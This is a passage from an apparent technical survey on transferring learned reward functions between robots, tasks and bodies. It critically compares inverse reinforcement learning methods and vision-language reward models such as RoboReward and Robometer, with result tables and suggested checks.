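| Keeps rising | Rises, then falls | The policy has found states where the reward is wrongly high |
| Falls | Falls | The policy training is unstable, so the result says little about the reward |
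| Levels off | Levels off near the expert's | The reward has transferred to these conditions |

If the true return falls while the learned return rises, the final policy's runs contain the states that the reward scores too highly. An engineer can add those runs to the training data as examples of poor behaviour, then relearn the reward and repeat the plan from step 3.

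## Adapting the reward to a structurally different target

Relearning the reward on a policy's failed runs can correct it in states where it was too high, but can't supply what was missing from the source tasks, such as a new goal, a different body or experience of driving a particular leg. Some information then has to come from the target task, such as a demonstration, a test for success or a record of how the target robot responds to its actions.

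### A leg that no source used

In the mildest of these cases, the body and the goal stay the same. Gui and Doshi disabled legs 0 and 1 of the Ant in one source and legs 0 and 3 in the other. In the target, only leg 0 worked.

Every frozen reward failed. Training on TraIRL's reward gave a return of 152, and training on those of AIRL-ME, RIME and I2L gave between 131 and 169, while the target's expert earned 1,655. An Ant that stood still would have earned about 1,000, far more than any of the trained robots. They probably fell early, which ends the episode, or wasted a lot of torque.

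Gui and Doshi attribute the failure to a loss of structural alignment, though they don't report the distance between the experts' abstract densities for this target. The explanation is plausible because the encoder was trained only on robots whose leg 0 hung limp, so it had no examples from which to learn how to represent a driven leg 0.

They then trained a new encoder on one expert run from the target, keeping the reward network frozen. The return rose to 1,397, which is 84 per cent of the expert's, or 61 per cent after subtracting from both the 1,000 that a robot earns by standing still. This is about the same as the 1,362 TraIRL earned on the same one-legged robot in the ten-source experiment, where the robot was a source with 50 expert runs and shared an encoder with nine others.

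The experiment lacks a control, a policy trained to imitate that single run without any source tasks. A run of up to 1,000 steps repeats the same stride many times, so imitation alone might have come close to 1,397. If an engineer can foresee the gap, replacing one of the sources with a robot that uses leg 0 is also simpler.

### A new goal

The assistive arm that went from feeding to scratching an itch faced a change of goal. In one source it fed a person who kept still, and in the other a person with tremors. The bonus that Gui and Doshi added for scratching was a constant c:

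reward in the target = R(z) + c at a goal state, and R(z) everywhere else.

| Reward used for scratching | I2L | TraIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward alone | −19.55 | −20.13 |
| Learned reward plus bonus | −10.07 | −3.82 |

The expert scored −1.18. Without the bonus, TraIRL's reward was no better than I2L's. The bonus closed 86 per cent of the gap between TraIRL and the expert, so most of the success depended on information an engineer added by hand.

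However, the same bonus closed only about half of I2L's gap. TraIRL's reward may therefore have helped the arm find where the bonus applies, perhaps by favouring controlled movement of the tool towards the body. A policy trained on the bonus alone would show whether it did, but Gui and Doshi don't report one. If that policy scored about −4, the feeding demonstrations would have contributed nothing and I2L's reward would have hindered learning.

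The bonus, which Gui and Doshi call reward shaping, is meant to change which policy is best, so it isn't potential-based shaping. TraIRL's learned reward lies between −1 and 1, so any bonus c above 2 makes every goal state score higher than every other state. With a smaller c, the arm might earn more reward by hovering wherever the feeding reward peaks. The robot also has to detect that it has reached the goal. This is easy in a simulator, but a real arm needs a sensor or someone to mark the spot.

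The transferred reward had a correlation of 0.86 with the true reward for scratching, which Gui and Doshi take as evidence that it generalises. They don't say whether they included the bonus when calculating the correlation. If they did, the bonus may account for some of the agreement. If they didn't, a reward with that correlation still trained a policy that scored −20.13. In either case, the figure depends on which states they sampled, and their p-value, below 0.001, shows only that the correlation isn't zero.

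More varied sources seem to help. A larger test used eight sources, covering feeding and scratching, still and trembling patients, and arms with and without a working wrist. The targets were four versions of giving a drink, two of them with a disabled elbow. TraIRL earned 83 to 97 per cent of the expert's return and I2L 58 to 81 per cent. But drinking is an easier target than scratching, because the arm already learns to bring something to the mouth in the feeding tasks, and Gui and Doshi don't say whether this test used the bonus.

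### A new body

Gui and Doshi transfer a reward from the Ant to the Half Cheetah, whose 17-number state doesn't fit the Ant's encoder. They train a new encoder and decoder that share the Ant's abstract state, and keep the Ant's encoder and decoders, the discriminator and the reward network frozen.

The new encoder learns from three losses. The VAE loss makes it keep enough information to rebuild the Half Cheetah's state. The discriminator loss trains it to give expert states codes that the Ant's discriminator scores highly, and learner states codes that score low. The *cycle loss* ties the new codes to the old ones in four steps:

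1. The new encoder turns a Half Cheetah state s into a code z.
2. One of the Ant's decoders turns z into an imaginary Ant state ŝ.
3. The Ant's encoder turns ŝ back into a code.
4. The loss is the difference between the two encoders' outputs, KL(p_new(z | s) ‖ p_Ant(z | ŝ)).

This keeps the new codes in the region where the Ant's networks are consistent with one another, which is also where the reward network was trained. But it doesn't determine which Half Cheetah state corresponds to which Ant state. Suppose the code were just the Ant's forward speed, and the Ant's networks copied it exactly. An encoder that mapped the Half Cheetah's speed v to v would have zero cycle loss, but so would one that mapped it to −v, which would make the reward favour running backward.

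The demonstration resolves this, because the discriminator loss is lower when the expert's codes fall where good Ants' codes fell. The robot trains on the frozen reward network applied to the new encoder's output, and changing the encoder can change which states score well almost as freely as training a new reward network. The reward therefore depends heavily on the demonstration, even though the reward network is frozen.

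The Half Cheetah earned 5,379 with one demonstration (*one-shot* transfer) and 4,822 with none (*zero-shot* transfer), or 84 and 75 per cent of the expert's 6,420. For this transfer, Gui and Doshi don't report results without the cycle loss or from any other method. The policy also trained while the encoder was still changing, so the relearning test has still to be done.

The zero-shot version still needs a stated goal. It adapts hindsight experience replay, a technique that normally treats a failed attempt as a success at whatever it achieved. Gui and Doshi instead alter states from the learner's runs, replacing the forward speed with a high value typical of an expert so that the altered states can serve as a demonstration. Some of these states may be physically impossible, such as a stumbling robot's joint angles combined with a high forward speed.

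An engineer using this version has to know that success means running fast, which number records the speed, and roughly what speed an expert reaches. Anyone who knows that could reward forward speed directly, which is most of the Half Cheetah's true reward. The score of 4,822 is also far higher than the scores on the intact Half Cheetah with rewards learned from a single damaged one. A reward learned from an Ant is unlikely to capture more about how a Half Cheetah should run than one learned from another Half Cheetah, so the speed criterion probably accounts for much of the score.

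### Learning the reward from video

Using camera images as input avoids the mismatch in state formats, because an image has the same format whatever body it shows. *XIRL* (Zakka et al., 2021) uses this to learn one reward from videos of several bodies doing the same task.

Their encoder learns by temporal cycle-consistency, which compares videos, unlike TraIRL's cycle loss. It takes a frame in one video, finds the closest match in a second video, and then finds the closest match to that back in the first. If frame 30 comes back as frame 33 on average, the loss is 3² = 9. To keep the loss low, the encoder has to describe how far the task has progressed, since that is what the videos have in common. The reward is then

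r = −(1/κ) × ‖code of the current image − g‖²,

where g is the average code of the videos' final frames and κ scales the result so that a typical starting position scores about −1.

Zakka and colleagues tested four simulated robots with different bodies on pushing three blocks into a zone. A long stick sweeps all the blocks at once and needs 48 frames on average, while a gripper moves them one at a time and needs 111. When the reward was learned from 1,000 demonstrations by each of three robots, the fourth learned the task faster with it than with other learned rewards. In a separate test, videos of people helped a simulated arm learn to push an object, but the researchers did not run any policy on a real robot.

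XIRL's encoder works on raw images, so changes in colour or texture can cause errors. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022) introduces GraphIRL, which keeps XIRL's loss and reward but replaces each image with a graph of the objects in it. An object detector supplies the corners of a box around each object and the distances between the boxes' centres, and a network models how the objects relate. When both the sweeper's body and the appearance of its surroundings changed, the gripper succeeded 58 per cent of the time with GraphIRL and 35 per cent with XIRL. The long stick succeeded 99 per cent of the time with GraphIRL and 56 per cent with XIRL.

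The researchers also learned rewards from 162 to 256 videos of people per task, used these rewards to train policies in simulation, and ran the policies on a real arm. The table gives success rates over 15 trials, with a hand-written reward for comparison.

| Task on the real arm | XIRL | Hand-written | GraphIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a marker | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Push a cube to a goal | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
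| Put a peg in a box | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

GraphIRL clearly improved on XIRL. In pushing, it succeeded in only two more trials out of 15 than the hand-written reward, so the two are about equal. Its lead over the hand-written reward was larger in simulation, at 0.83 to 0.51. With only 49 videos, a quarter of the total, its simulated success rate for pushing fell from 0.80 to 0.67.

A recent successor, XIPER, changes the image instead of abstracting from it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) train one network to predict the next frame of the expert's videos and another to redraw the learner's images to look like the expert's. The reward is the log probability that the prediction network assigns to the redrawn frame, plus an exploration bonus. XIPER needs no demonstrations from the target body, only images of it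 acting at random, which the experiments collected over 50 episodes per task.

XIPER did better than its rivals on most simulated tasks, but the change of body was small, as the learner was just a thicker version of the expert. For real robots, Yang and colleagues examined the reward's scores on recorded data but didn't train a policy. XIPER probably suits small changes of body best, because it rewards looking like the expert from moment to moment. A gripper that moves blocks one at a time will never look like a stick that sweeps them up together. XIRL's reward doesn't need that resemblance, because it depends only on task progress.

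Much recent work on learning from people no longer learns a reward. *EasyMimic* (2026) lists reward functions as one form of high-level information to extract from human video, but it aligns human hand movements with robot actions instead. *UniSkill* (Kim, Kang et al., 2025) transfers learned descriptions of skills to robot policies. *Trajectory Conditioned Cross-embodiment Skill Transfer* (2025) transfers the motion itself and counts dependence on reinforcement learning as a weakness of earlier methods. These approaches avoid a new round of trial and error for every robot, but the robot must be able to move roughly as the person did, whereas a robot trained with a reward can find a different motion.

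### Inferring a new goal from one demonstration

When targets differ in their goals but belong to one family, such as pushing a mug to different places, a method can learn the family in advance. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes each task with a short list of numbers m, called a context variable. An inference network estimates m from a demonstration, and the reward network takes m and the state as inputs. The training demonstrations come from many tasks and need no labels.

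The method, PEMIRL, trains the reward with AIRL's classifier. Used alone, the classifier could produce an average reward for all the tasks that does not depend on m. PEMIRL therefore adds a term that is high when the inference network can recover m from runs that the policy produced for that m. The network can do this only if the reward leads to different behaviour for different values of m. In one maze comparison, removing the term lowered the return from −14 to −39.

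For a new task, the engineer supplies one demonstration, infers m from it, and trains a new policy on the resulting reward with m held fixed. Yu and colleagues changed the dynamics after the demonstration and before this training, either by moving the maze's wall from left to right or by disabling and shortening the Ant's front legs.

| Method | Maze with wall moved | Ant with front legs disabled |
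|---|---|---|
| Best reused policy | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| New policy, AIRL reward | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy, PEMIRL reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

This Ant's returns are on a different scale from those in the one-leg test. The demonstration came from the intact robot, which is a practical advantage because TraIRL's one-shot method requires an expert run on the changed robot.

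The maze experiment is better evidence of transfer to new goals than the Ant experiment. Yu and colleagues trained on 100 maze tasks and tested on goals outside that set, but the Ant had only two tasks, running forward and running backward, so the demonstration only determined which of two familiar directions the reward favoured. PEMIRL reached 46 per cent of the expert's return on the Ant, not much above the roughly 40 per cent that AIRL reached in Fu and colleagues' test with a single direction. AIRL did much worse in Yu and colleagues' Ant test because it learned one reward for both directions.

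PEMIRL needs fewer demonstrations but no less trial and error. Training on its reward took 5.4 million steps in the maze and 18 million on the Ant, compared with 4 million and 15 million for the true reward. It also needs enough related tasks. For example, two feeding tasks would give it little basis for interpreting a demonstration of scratching. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) applies the same idea outside robotics, to models of large populations.

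### Learning from the source with the target in view

An engineer may have plenty of recorded behaviour from the target task, but none from an expert. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use such records while learning from the source task. In their setting, only the dynamics, the discount factor and the weight on entropy may differ between source and target.

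The usual *modular* approach estimates the reward from the source, holds it fixed, and then computes how valuable each action is in the target. The *coupled* approach solves the source and target equations together, so the source estimate can still adjust while the target is being solved.

Both approaches need an *anchor* to choose among the rewards that fit the source expert. An anchor specifies what some reference behaviour earns in each state, for example that giving a patient no treatment always earns 0. A wrong anchor can ruin the transfer. In the cart example from the section on source tasks, assuming that the red button always earns 0 selects the shaped table that misled the rewired cart. Coupling can't correct this error, and Hao and colleagues state that their analysis covers only what happens after someone has chosen the anchor.

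They trace errors in the target's values to errors in the estimated source dynamics, errors in the estimated target dynamics, and the *source residual*, which is the amount by which the fitted source values fail to satisfy their own equation. The modular approach passes on all three. The coupled approach cancels the direct effect of the residual near the correct solution.

An invented example shows why this is possible. Suppose a source value q should satisfy q = 1 + 0.9q, so q = 10, but the fitting stops at 9.8. The right-hand side is then 9.82, leaving a residual of 0.02. The modular approach carries 9.8 into the target. But dividing the residual by 1 − 0.9 gives the missing 0.2, and solving the two sets of equations together makes this correction implicitly. If the estimated dynamics were wrong, the 0.9 would be wrong too, and the correction would not recover the missing 0.2.

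For both approaches, the bound on the squared error in the target's values shrinks with the square root of the amount of data from each environment. Coupling isn't always better, because it has to search over source and target functions at once. Both bounds also hold only if the source data cover the states and actions that matter in the target, a condition the Ant running on leg 0 would violate.

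Hao and colleagues tested the approaches on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions, not on a robot. The following results are averages over ten data sets and ten seeds, with 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes of 20 steps each.

| Error in the target (lower is better) | Modular | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in action values | 5.41 | 3.17 |
| Squared error in state values | 83.4 | 6.7 |
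| Return lost by the policy | 0.171 | 0.168 |

Coupling made the value estimates far more accurate but improved the policy by less than 2 per cent, or about 4 per cent when entropy was weighted more heavily. A policy only needs to rank the better actions higher, and the modular approach already did that nearly as well. The added accuracy would matter more to someone who must predict a policy's performance before deploying it.

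A variant that started from the modular solution and learned a joint correction estimated target values about as accurately, but its squared reward error rose from 5.6 to 18.6. Good results in one target therefore don't mean that the same reward can be frozen and reused in another.

### Adapting or starting again

The intact Half Cheetah is the one target for which Gui and Doshi report both adapted rewards and a reward learned from scratch.

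| Source of the reward | Information from the target | Return | Share of expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intact Half Cheetah itself | 50 demonstrations | 6,212 | 97% |
| Two damaged Half Cheetahs | None | 5,835 | 91% |
| Two damaged Ants, adapted | One demonstration | 5,379 | 84% |
| Two damaged Ants, adapted | A stated speed criterion | 4,822 | 75% |
| One damaged Half Cheetah | None | 3,159 or 3,352 | 49% or 52% |

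Two well-chosen sources with the same body as the target did better than a reward adapted from a different body, and they required no data from the target. An engineer should therefore look for closer sources before building a new encoder. If there are none, the choice is between adapting with one demonstration and collecting about 50. Here the other 49 demonstrations added 13 percentage points. Collecting them takes little effort if a trained policy generates them, but a lot if each one requires an hour of a patient's time.

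Before adapting a reward, the engineer should train a baseline on the available target demonstrations alone, either by learning a reward from them or by imitating them directly. The one-shot experiments lack this control, which takes little work to add. If the adapted reward does no better than the baseline, the sources are contributing nothing and the engineer can drop them. If it does better, repeating the comparison with 5 and then 20 demonstrations shows when the advantage disappears.

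A single demonstration may also be too little to adapt the reward. Halving ConTraIRL's target anchors nearly halved its score on the Half Cheetah, so an engineer who plans to rely on very little target data should first check how quickly performance falls as data are removed.

When the goal changes, the best approach depends on whether success is easy to test and how many similar goals will follow. If a simple test can recognise success, adding a bonus for it to the old reward takes the least work, and comparing the result with a policy trained on the bonus alone shows whether the old reward is worth keeping. If no such test exists but many similar goals will follow, demonstrating a large family of tasks for a method like PEMIRL spreads the effort over all of them. For a single new goal that is hard to specify, it is usually safer to collect enough demonstrations to start again, because a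 reward learned for the old goal may lead the robot away from the new one.

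## Using a reward model trained on many robots and tasks

When a new goal is easy to put into words, an engineer may be able to use an existing reward model instead of learning a new reward. Several research groups have released models that take a video of a robot and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the table", and score how much of the task the robot has completed. Each group started from a *vision-language model*, a neural network pretrained on large collections of images and text, and trained it further on recordings of many robots doing many tasks.

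These models rely on pretrained image and language features, whereas TraIRL learns shared features from robot states. As in XIRL, images make different robot bodies comparable. The instruction specifies the goal, and measuring progress from start to finish puts very different tasks on one scale. The dynamics hardly affect the score, because an open drawer looks much the same whichever joints pulled it open.

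Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that this approach can miss physical details of progress that an instruction may not specify, especially in a long task. It can also miss what the robot did earlier, which a single image may not show, as in the empty-drawer problem.

Tests of these models can involve new tasks, scenes or bodies. A new task is usually an instruction that was not in the training data, a new scene has different objects or camera angles, and a new body is a robot that was not in the training data. Most successes on real robots so far involve new tasks and scenes on robots that were in the training data.

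### Rewards from human videos

An early version of this idea used an example video instead of an instruction. In *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, Chen, Nair and Finn (2021) trained a classifier called DVD to decide whether two videos show the same task. Each training example has three videos, two of one task and one of another, and any of them can show a person or a robot. The classifier learns to give the matching pair a high similarity score and a mismatched pair a low one.

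Human videos far outnumbered robot videos, so the researchers drew each video from the robot data with probability one half.

The engineer specifies a new task with a video of a person doing it. The robot uses a second network to predict what it would see for each of many possible action sequences, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video best matches the person's. Adding human videos to the robot training videos raised success in unseen scenes and tasks by 15 to 20 percentage points. With DVD, a real WidowX arm could also do an unseen task in an unseen scene. Because the robot planned its actions instead of training a policy, these results don't show whether the reward would pass the relearning test.

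### RoboReward

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model that scores a whole episode from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). Most of their data came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations from many laboratories. They took up to 1,200 episodes from each of its data sets, and added data from RoboArena, where people score different policies on real Franka arms.

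The Open X-Embodiment episodes are all successes, so the researchers created failures from them in two ways.

- *Counterfactual relabelling* keeps the video and changes the instruction. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans alternative commands that the robot's behaviour would satisfy to different degrees. A smaller language model writes the commands, and GPT-5 mini rejects inconsistent sets. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress towards putting the pepper on a shelf, but none towards cleaning the pot.
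- *Negative clipping* keeps the instruction and ends the video early. GPT-5 mini then checks that the lower score fits what the shortened video shows.

The researchers used the resulting 45,072 examples to train two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They chose a five-point scale after a test in simulation, where policies trained much faster on learned progress scores than on learned judgements of success or failure.

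The table shows how the invented failures affected the smaller model. Its error is the average distance between the predicted and correct scores.

| Training data | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus relabelled failures | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus clipped failures | 0.845 | 0.806 |

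Without the invented failures, reward training made the model worse overall than it was before. This is probably because every failure in that mixture came from a Franka arm in RoboArena, so the model could learn that other robots always succeed. However, the benchmark's failures outside RoboArena were made by the same relabelling and clipping process as the invented failures. Some of the improvement from adding invented failures may therefore come from the model's familiarity with that process, and the robot's own failures may look different.

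### Comparing 22 models

The benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 episodes covering 14 types of robot, and a person checked each score. The benchmark's original task descriptions don't appear in the training set, but its robots do, so it tests new instructions rather than new robots. The overall error gives equal weight to each of 23 subsets, most of which come from a single laboratory's data set.

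| Model | Rank of 22 | Overall error | Best subset | Worst subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.665 | 0.100 | 1.394 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 | 0.158 | 1.592 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 | 0.211 | 1.366 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 0.845 | 0.330 | 1.933 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 0.851 | 0.283 | 1.789 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 7 | 0.892 | 0.420 | 1.423 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 | 0.300 | 2.070 |
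| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 22 | 1.607 | 1.320 | 2.733 |

GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage because it helped create and check the labels, and the human checkers could read its reasoning. On RoboArena, where people assigned the original scores, its error was 0.862, slightly worse than the much smaller Qwen3-VL 8B's 0.847. The general-purpose models in this comparison date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence of how their late-2026 successors would do.

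The large differences between subsets matter more to an engineer with one particular robot. Reward training improved Qwen3-VL 8B on 19 subsets, left it unchanged on one and made it worse on three. Those three all had fewer than 400 training examples, while all 17 subsets with more than 400 improved. The error rose from 0.70 to 1.20 for a Franka arm doing household tasks, and from 1.09 to 1.39 for a pair of xArm robots handling towels. The smaller model also got worse on both of these subsets.

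This pattern suggests that large sources can outweigh small ones. It isn't conclusive, because two other small sources improved and the sources also differ in ways other than size.

### From accurate scores to better policies

Lee and colleagues tested whether a learned reward's accuracy on recorded episodes predicts its usefulness. They trained policies in simulation using versions of the reward model from several stages of its training. Across three manipulation tasks, the correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the policies' success rates was 0.83.

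They then used two of the models to train a real WidowX arm. Each run started from a pretrained policy and lasted 6,000 steps, with one reward at the end of each episode. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
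| A person | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate reward model produced better policies, although two models are too few to establish a trend on real robots. Neither task appeared in RoboReward's training data, but the WidowX robot did, and its main data set was the third largest source.

Gemini Robotics-ER's mistakes show how a reward model can mislead a policy. It gave full marks when the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed, and when the monkey was still hanging above the towel. But it gave only 2 out of 5 to an episode in which the drawer opened.

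### Robometer

RoboReward gives one score for an episode's final state. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to score each frame. For a successful demonstration, the progress label can rise steadily with time, so a frame halfway through gets 0.5. A failed attempt can't be labelled this way, because the robot may approach the goal, drop the object and start again.

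Robometer can still learn from failed attempts by comparing videos. It takes two videos and an instruction as input, and three small networks on top of Qwen3-VL 4B make separate predictions:

- the progress at each frame of the first video, as probabilities over ten levels
- whether the robot has finished the task at each frame of the first video
- which video does the task better

Training adds the three losses with equal weight. The pairs of videos come from three sources:

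1. *Different quality.* One video is a success and the other a failure at the same task, or people have given the two attempts different scores.
2. *Different tasks.* The video that matches the instruction should win, and the other has a progress label of zero throughout.
3. *Rewinding.* One video plays a demonstration forward. The other plays all or part of it backward, so its progress labels fall. If it runs to three quarters of the way and back to half, its labels rise to 0.75 and then fall to 0.5.

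Recordings often continue after the robot has finished the task, which would make the time-based labels too low. The researchers watched ten recordings from each source to decide where the task usually ended. Where the end point varied too much, they used that source's data only for comparisons.

To test the model, the researchers collected videos at three universities, with scenes and three robots that were not in the training data. They measured how well the model's final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. The measure, *Kendall's tau*, is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one.

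| Model and training data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 4B | 0.50 |
| Robometer, RoboReward's data | 0.55 |
| Robometer, full data, progress labels only | 0.31 |
| Robometer, full data without failures, with comparisons | 0.54 |
| Robometer, full data and method | 0.64 |

With the same data and base model as RoboReward 4B, Robometer's method raised the ranking score by 0.05, and its larger data set added another 0.09. Of the three kinds of pairs, removing the rewinding pairs lowered the score most, to 0.48.

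The correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos, a common alternative measure, showed little of this difference. It was 0.93 for the version with progress labels only and 0.94 for the full model. A model that raised its score steadily in every video, successful or not, would have a perfect correlation but be useless as a reward.

Robometer did about as well on new robots as on familiar ones. Its average ranking score was 0.64 on the three new robots and 0.65 on the three data sets with familiar robots. This evidence is encouraging but imprecise, because the tasks also differed between data sets and some data sets were small (the smallest had 24 videos).

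### Training real robots with Robometer

Liang and colleagues used Robometer to improve a pretrained policy on a real Franka arm that had to take a bowl from a dish rack and put it on a table. Robometer supplied rewards at each step and detected when the robot had succeeded, so a person only had to reset the scene. After about 40 minutes of training, the success rate, measured over 20 trials, rose from 20 to 85 per cent. With RoboReward 4B in place of Robometer, it reached 55 per cent. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then adding the lid, Robometer raised the success rate from 20 to 70 per cent, while RoboReward did not improve it.

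RoboReward's problem was false positives. Of the 51 episodes it marked as successes in the bowl task, 45 were failures, often because the robot had moved the wrong object. Robometer marked 18 episodes as successes, all correctly. The comparison somewhat disadvantages RoboReward because it was designed to score complete episodes, but here it had to decide when to end them.

The Franka arm is one of the most common robots in Robometer's training data, so a test on the SO-101, which is not in that data, is better evidence of transfer to a new body. Policies trained for that robot on recorded successes and failures succeeded, on average over two tasks, 2.4 times as often with Robometer's rewards as with the best alternative.

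Few of these experiments resemble the relearning test, because the policies on real robots trained only briefly and either started from pretrained policies or learned from recorded demonstrations. The closest test was in simulation, where a version of Robometer trained on other tasks provided rewards for closing a drawer and a microwave. Policies trained from scratch with these rewards needed a quarter to a half as much experience as those trained only on a success signal.

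### Which data dominate

Robometer's training set, RBM-1M, has about 1.06 million recordings covering 21 types of robot, but they are spread very unevenly. The Open X-Embodiment dataset supplies 42 per cent, and two mobile robots with two arms each, the AgiBot G1 and the Galaxea R1 Lite, supply another 31 per cent. The sources that include failures are even more concentrated, with about 73 per cent of their recordings showing a simulated Franka arm.

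These shares may differ from the mix of data the model learns from. Training first picks one of the three kinds of pairs and then chooses videos that can form it, so a small source of failures may appear more often than its size suggests. Training also uses only about 416,000 pairs, too few to include every recording.

Both Lee and colleagues and Liang and colleagues varied the kinds of failures and comparisons in their experiments, but neither group removed or reweighted the data from individual robots. Their results therefore don't show how much any one robot contributes or whether it crowds out others.

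The closest evidence comes from Robometer's comparison of two data sets. Replacing RoboReward's 45,000 examples with RBM-1M raised the average ranking score from 0.53 to 0.70 on four of the six test sets. On the other two, both with two-armed robots, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.48 and from 0.65 to 0.57, even though RBM-1M has over 300,000 recordings of two-armed robots. The drops may be noise, since one of these test sets has only 27 videos, but an average gain still doesn't guarantee a gain on a particular robot.

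A direct test would leave one robot out of training at a time, keep the total number of examples fixed, and measure ranking on every robot. Repeating the test with each robot weighted equally would show whether source imbalance causes the weak results. Each training run takes about two days on four H200 GPUs, so testing all 21 types of robot would take about six weeks on the same machine.

### Three separate reward models

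Robometer makes its three predictions with one network, whereas *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses three separately trained versions of Qwen3-VL 8B. The first compares an earlier frame with the current one and returns +1 if the robot has moved closer to the goal or −1 if it has moved away. The second estimates progress from 0 to 1, and the third decides whether the task is complete. The models take one or two current frames as input and can also use the episode's first frame as a reference.

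The labels come from the order of frames in demonstrations from 24 sources, so the method needs no human scores. But it assumes that later frames always show more progress, which is wrong when a demonstrator slips and recovers. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) addresses that case with a benchmark and a model that carries information forward through the video. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses no demonstrations and takes the probability of success as the reward.

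Wu and colleagues compared several rewards by using each to improve the same pretrained policy on simulated tasks that their models had not trained on.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Simulator's true reward | 60.7% |
| Large Reward Models, progress only | 58.9% |
| Robometer 4B | 57.4% |
| Large Reward Models, all three added | 55.3% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |

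The progress model did best among the learned rewards, but the differences are small. Even the true reward improved the policy by only 5 percentage points, and results varied by 1 to 3 points between evaluation seeds. Each reward trained only one policy, so the table doesn't establish a reliable ranking. It shows that a general reward model can fail to improve a policy or make it slightly worse.

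On two real robots, the researchers used the progress model to select data instead of training by trial and error. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, kept or repeated the attempts with high scores, and trained the policy to imitate them.

| Task | Before | Selected by ordinary Qwen3-VL | Selected by the progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
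| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The specialised model improved all four policies, while the ordinary one made two of them worse. The experiment did not compare the models with a person choosing the successful attempts, which would take little time for 60 short videos.

### Choosing between the two approaches

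A general reward model is most useful when a camera can show whether the robot has finished, as in many tabletop tasks. It is less suitable for the Ant or the Half Cheetah, because running has no end point to measure progress toward, and the torque penalty doesn't appear in an image. Liang and colleagues also warn that Robometer can't detect contact forces or an unstable grip until they have a visible effect.

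| | Reward from a few chosen sources | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Input from the engineer | Demonstrations in at least two versions of the task | An instruction and a suitable camera view |
| Training cost | 16 to 26 hours on a desktop computer for ConTraIRL | None for a released model |
| Cost of each score | Very low, using a small network | About 0.36 seconds for the progress model of Wu and colleagues |
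| Typical failure | The reward favours habits of the source robots | The reward is high for the wrong object or a near miss |

Scoring time adds up during reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues trained for 768,000 steps and requested a score every ten steps. Handling those requests one at a time, at 0.36 seconds each, would take nearly eight hours. Their comparison model takes about seven seconds per score, which makes it impractical for most online training.

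Before training a policy, an engineer can record about 20 successes and 20 failures on the actual robot and compare the reward model's scores for them. The failures should include near misses and attempts with the wrong object. A successful video should score lower when it is played backward or paired with an instruction for a different task. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning should make little difference, but *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) documents models that give contradictory rewards when the wording changes. Robometer trains on mismatched instructions and reversed videos, so passing those two checks is weaker evidence than ranking the robot's own failures correctly.

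Progress scores need a further check on long tasks. When Liang and colleagues gave Robometer the brief instruction "make coffee", its score stalled or fell even as the robot advanced. A more detailed instruction fixed this, and dividing a task into stages is another option. But Robometer uses only eight frames from each video, so it can miss a brief event that determines whether a later stage counts.

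If a general model ranks the robot's attempts poorly, further training on local data may fix this. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer further on a new collection of robot failures for about eight hours on one GPU, which raised its ranking score from 0.44 to 0.79. The same training raised the score of an ordinary Qwen3-VL to only 0.07, so most of the benefit depended on Robometer's earlier training. The collection had about 10,700 recordings, far more than most laboratories could make for one task, and the experiment doesn't show how few would be enough.
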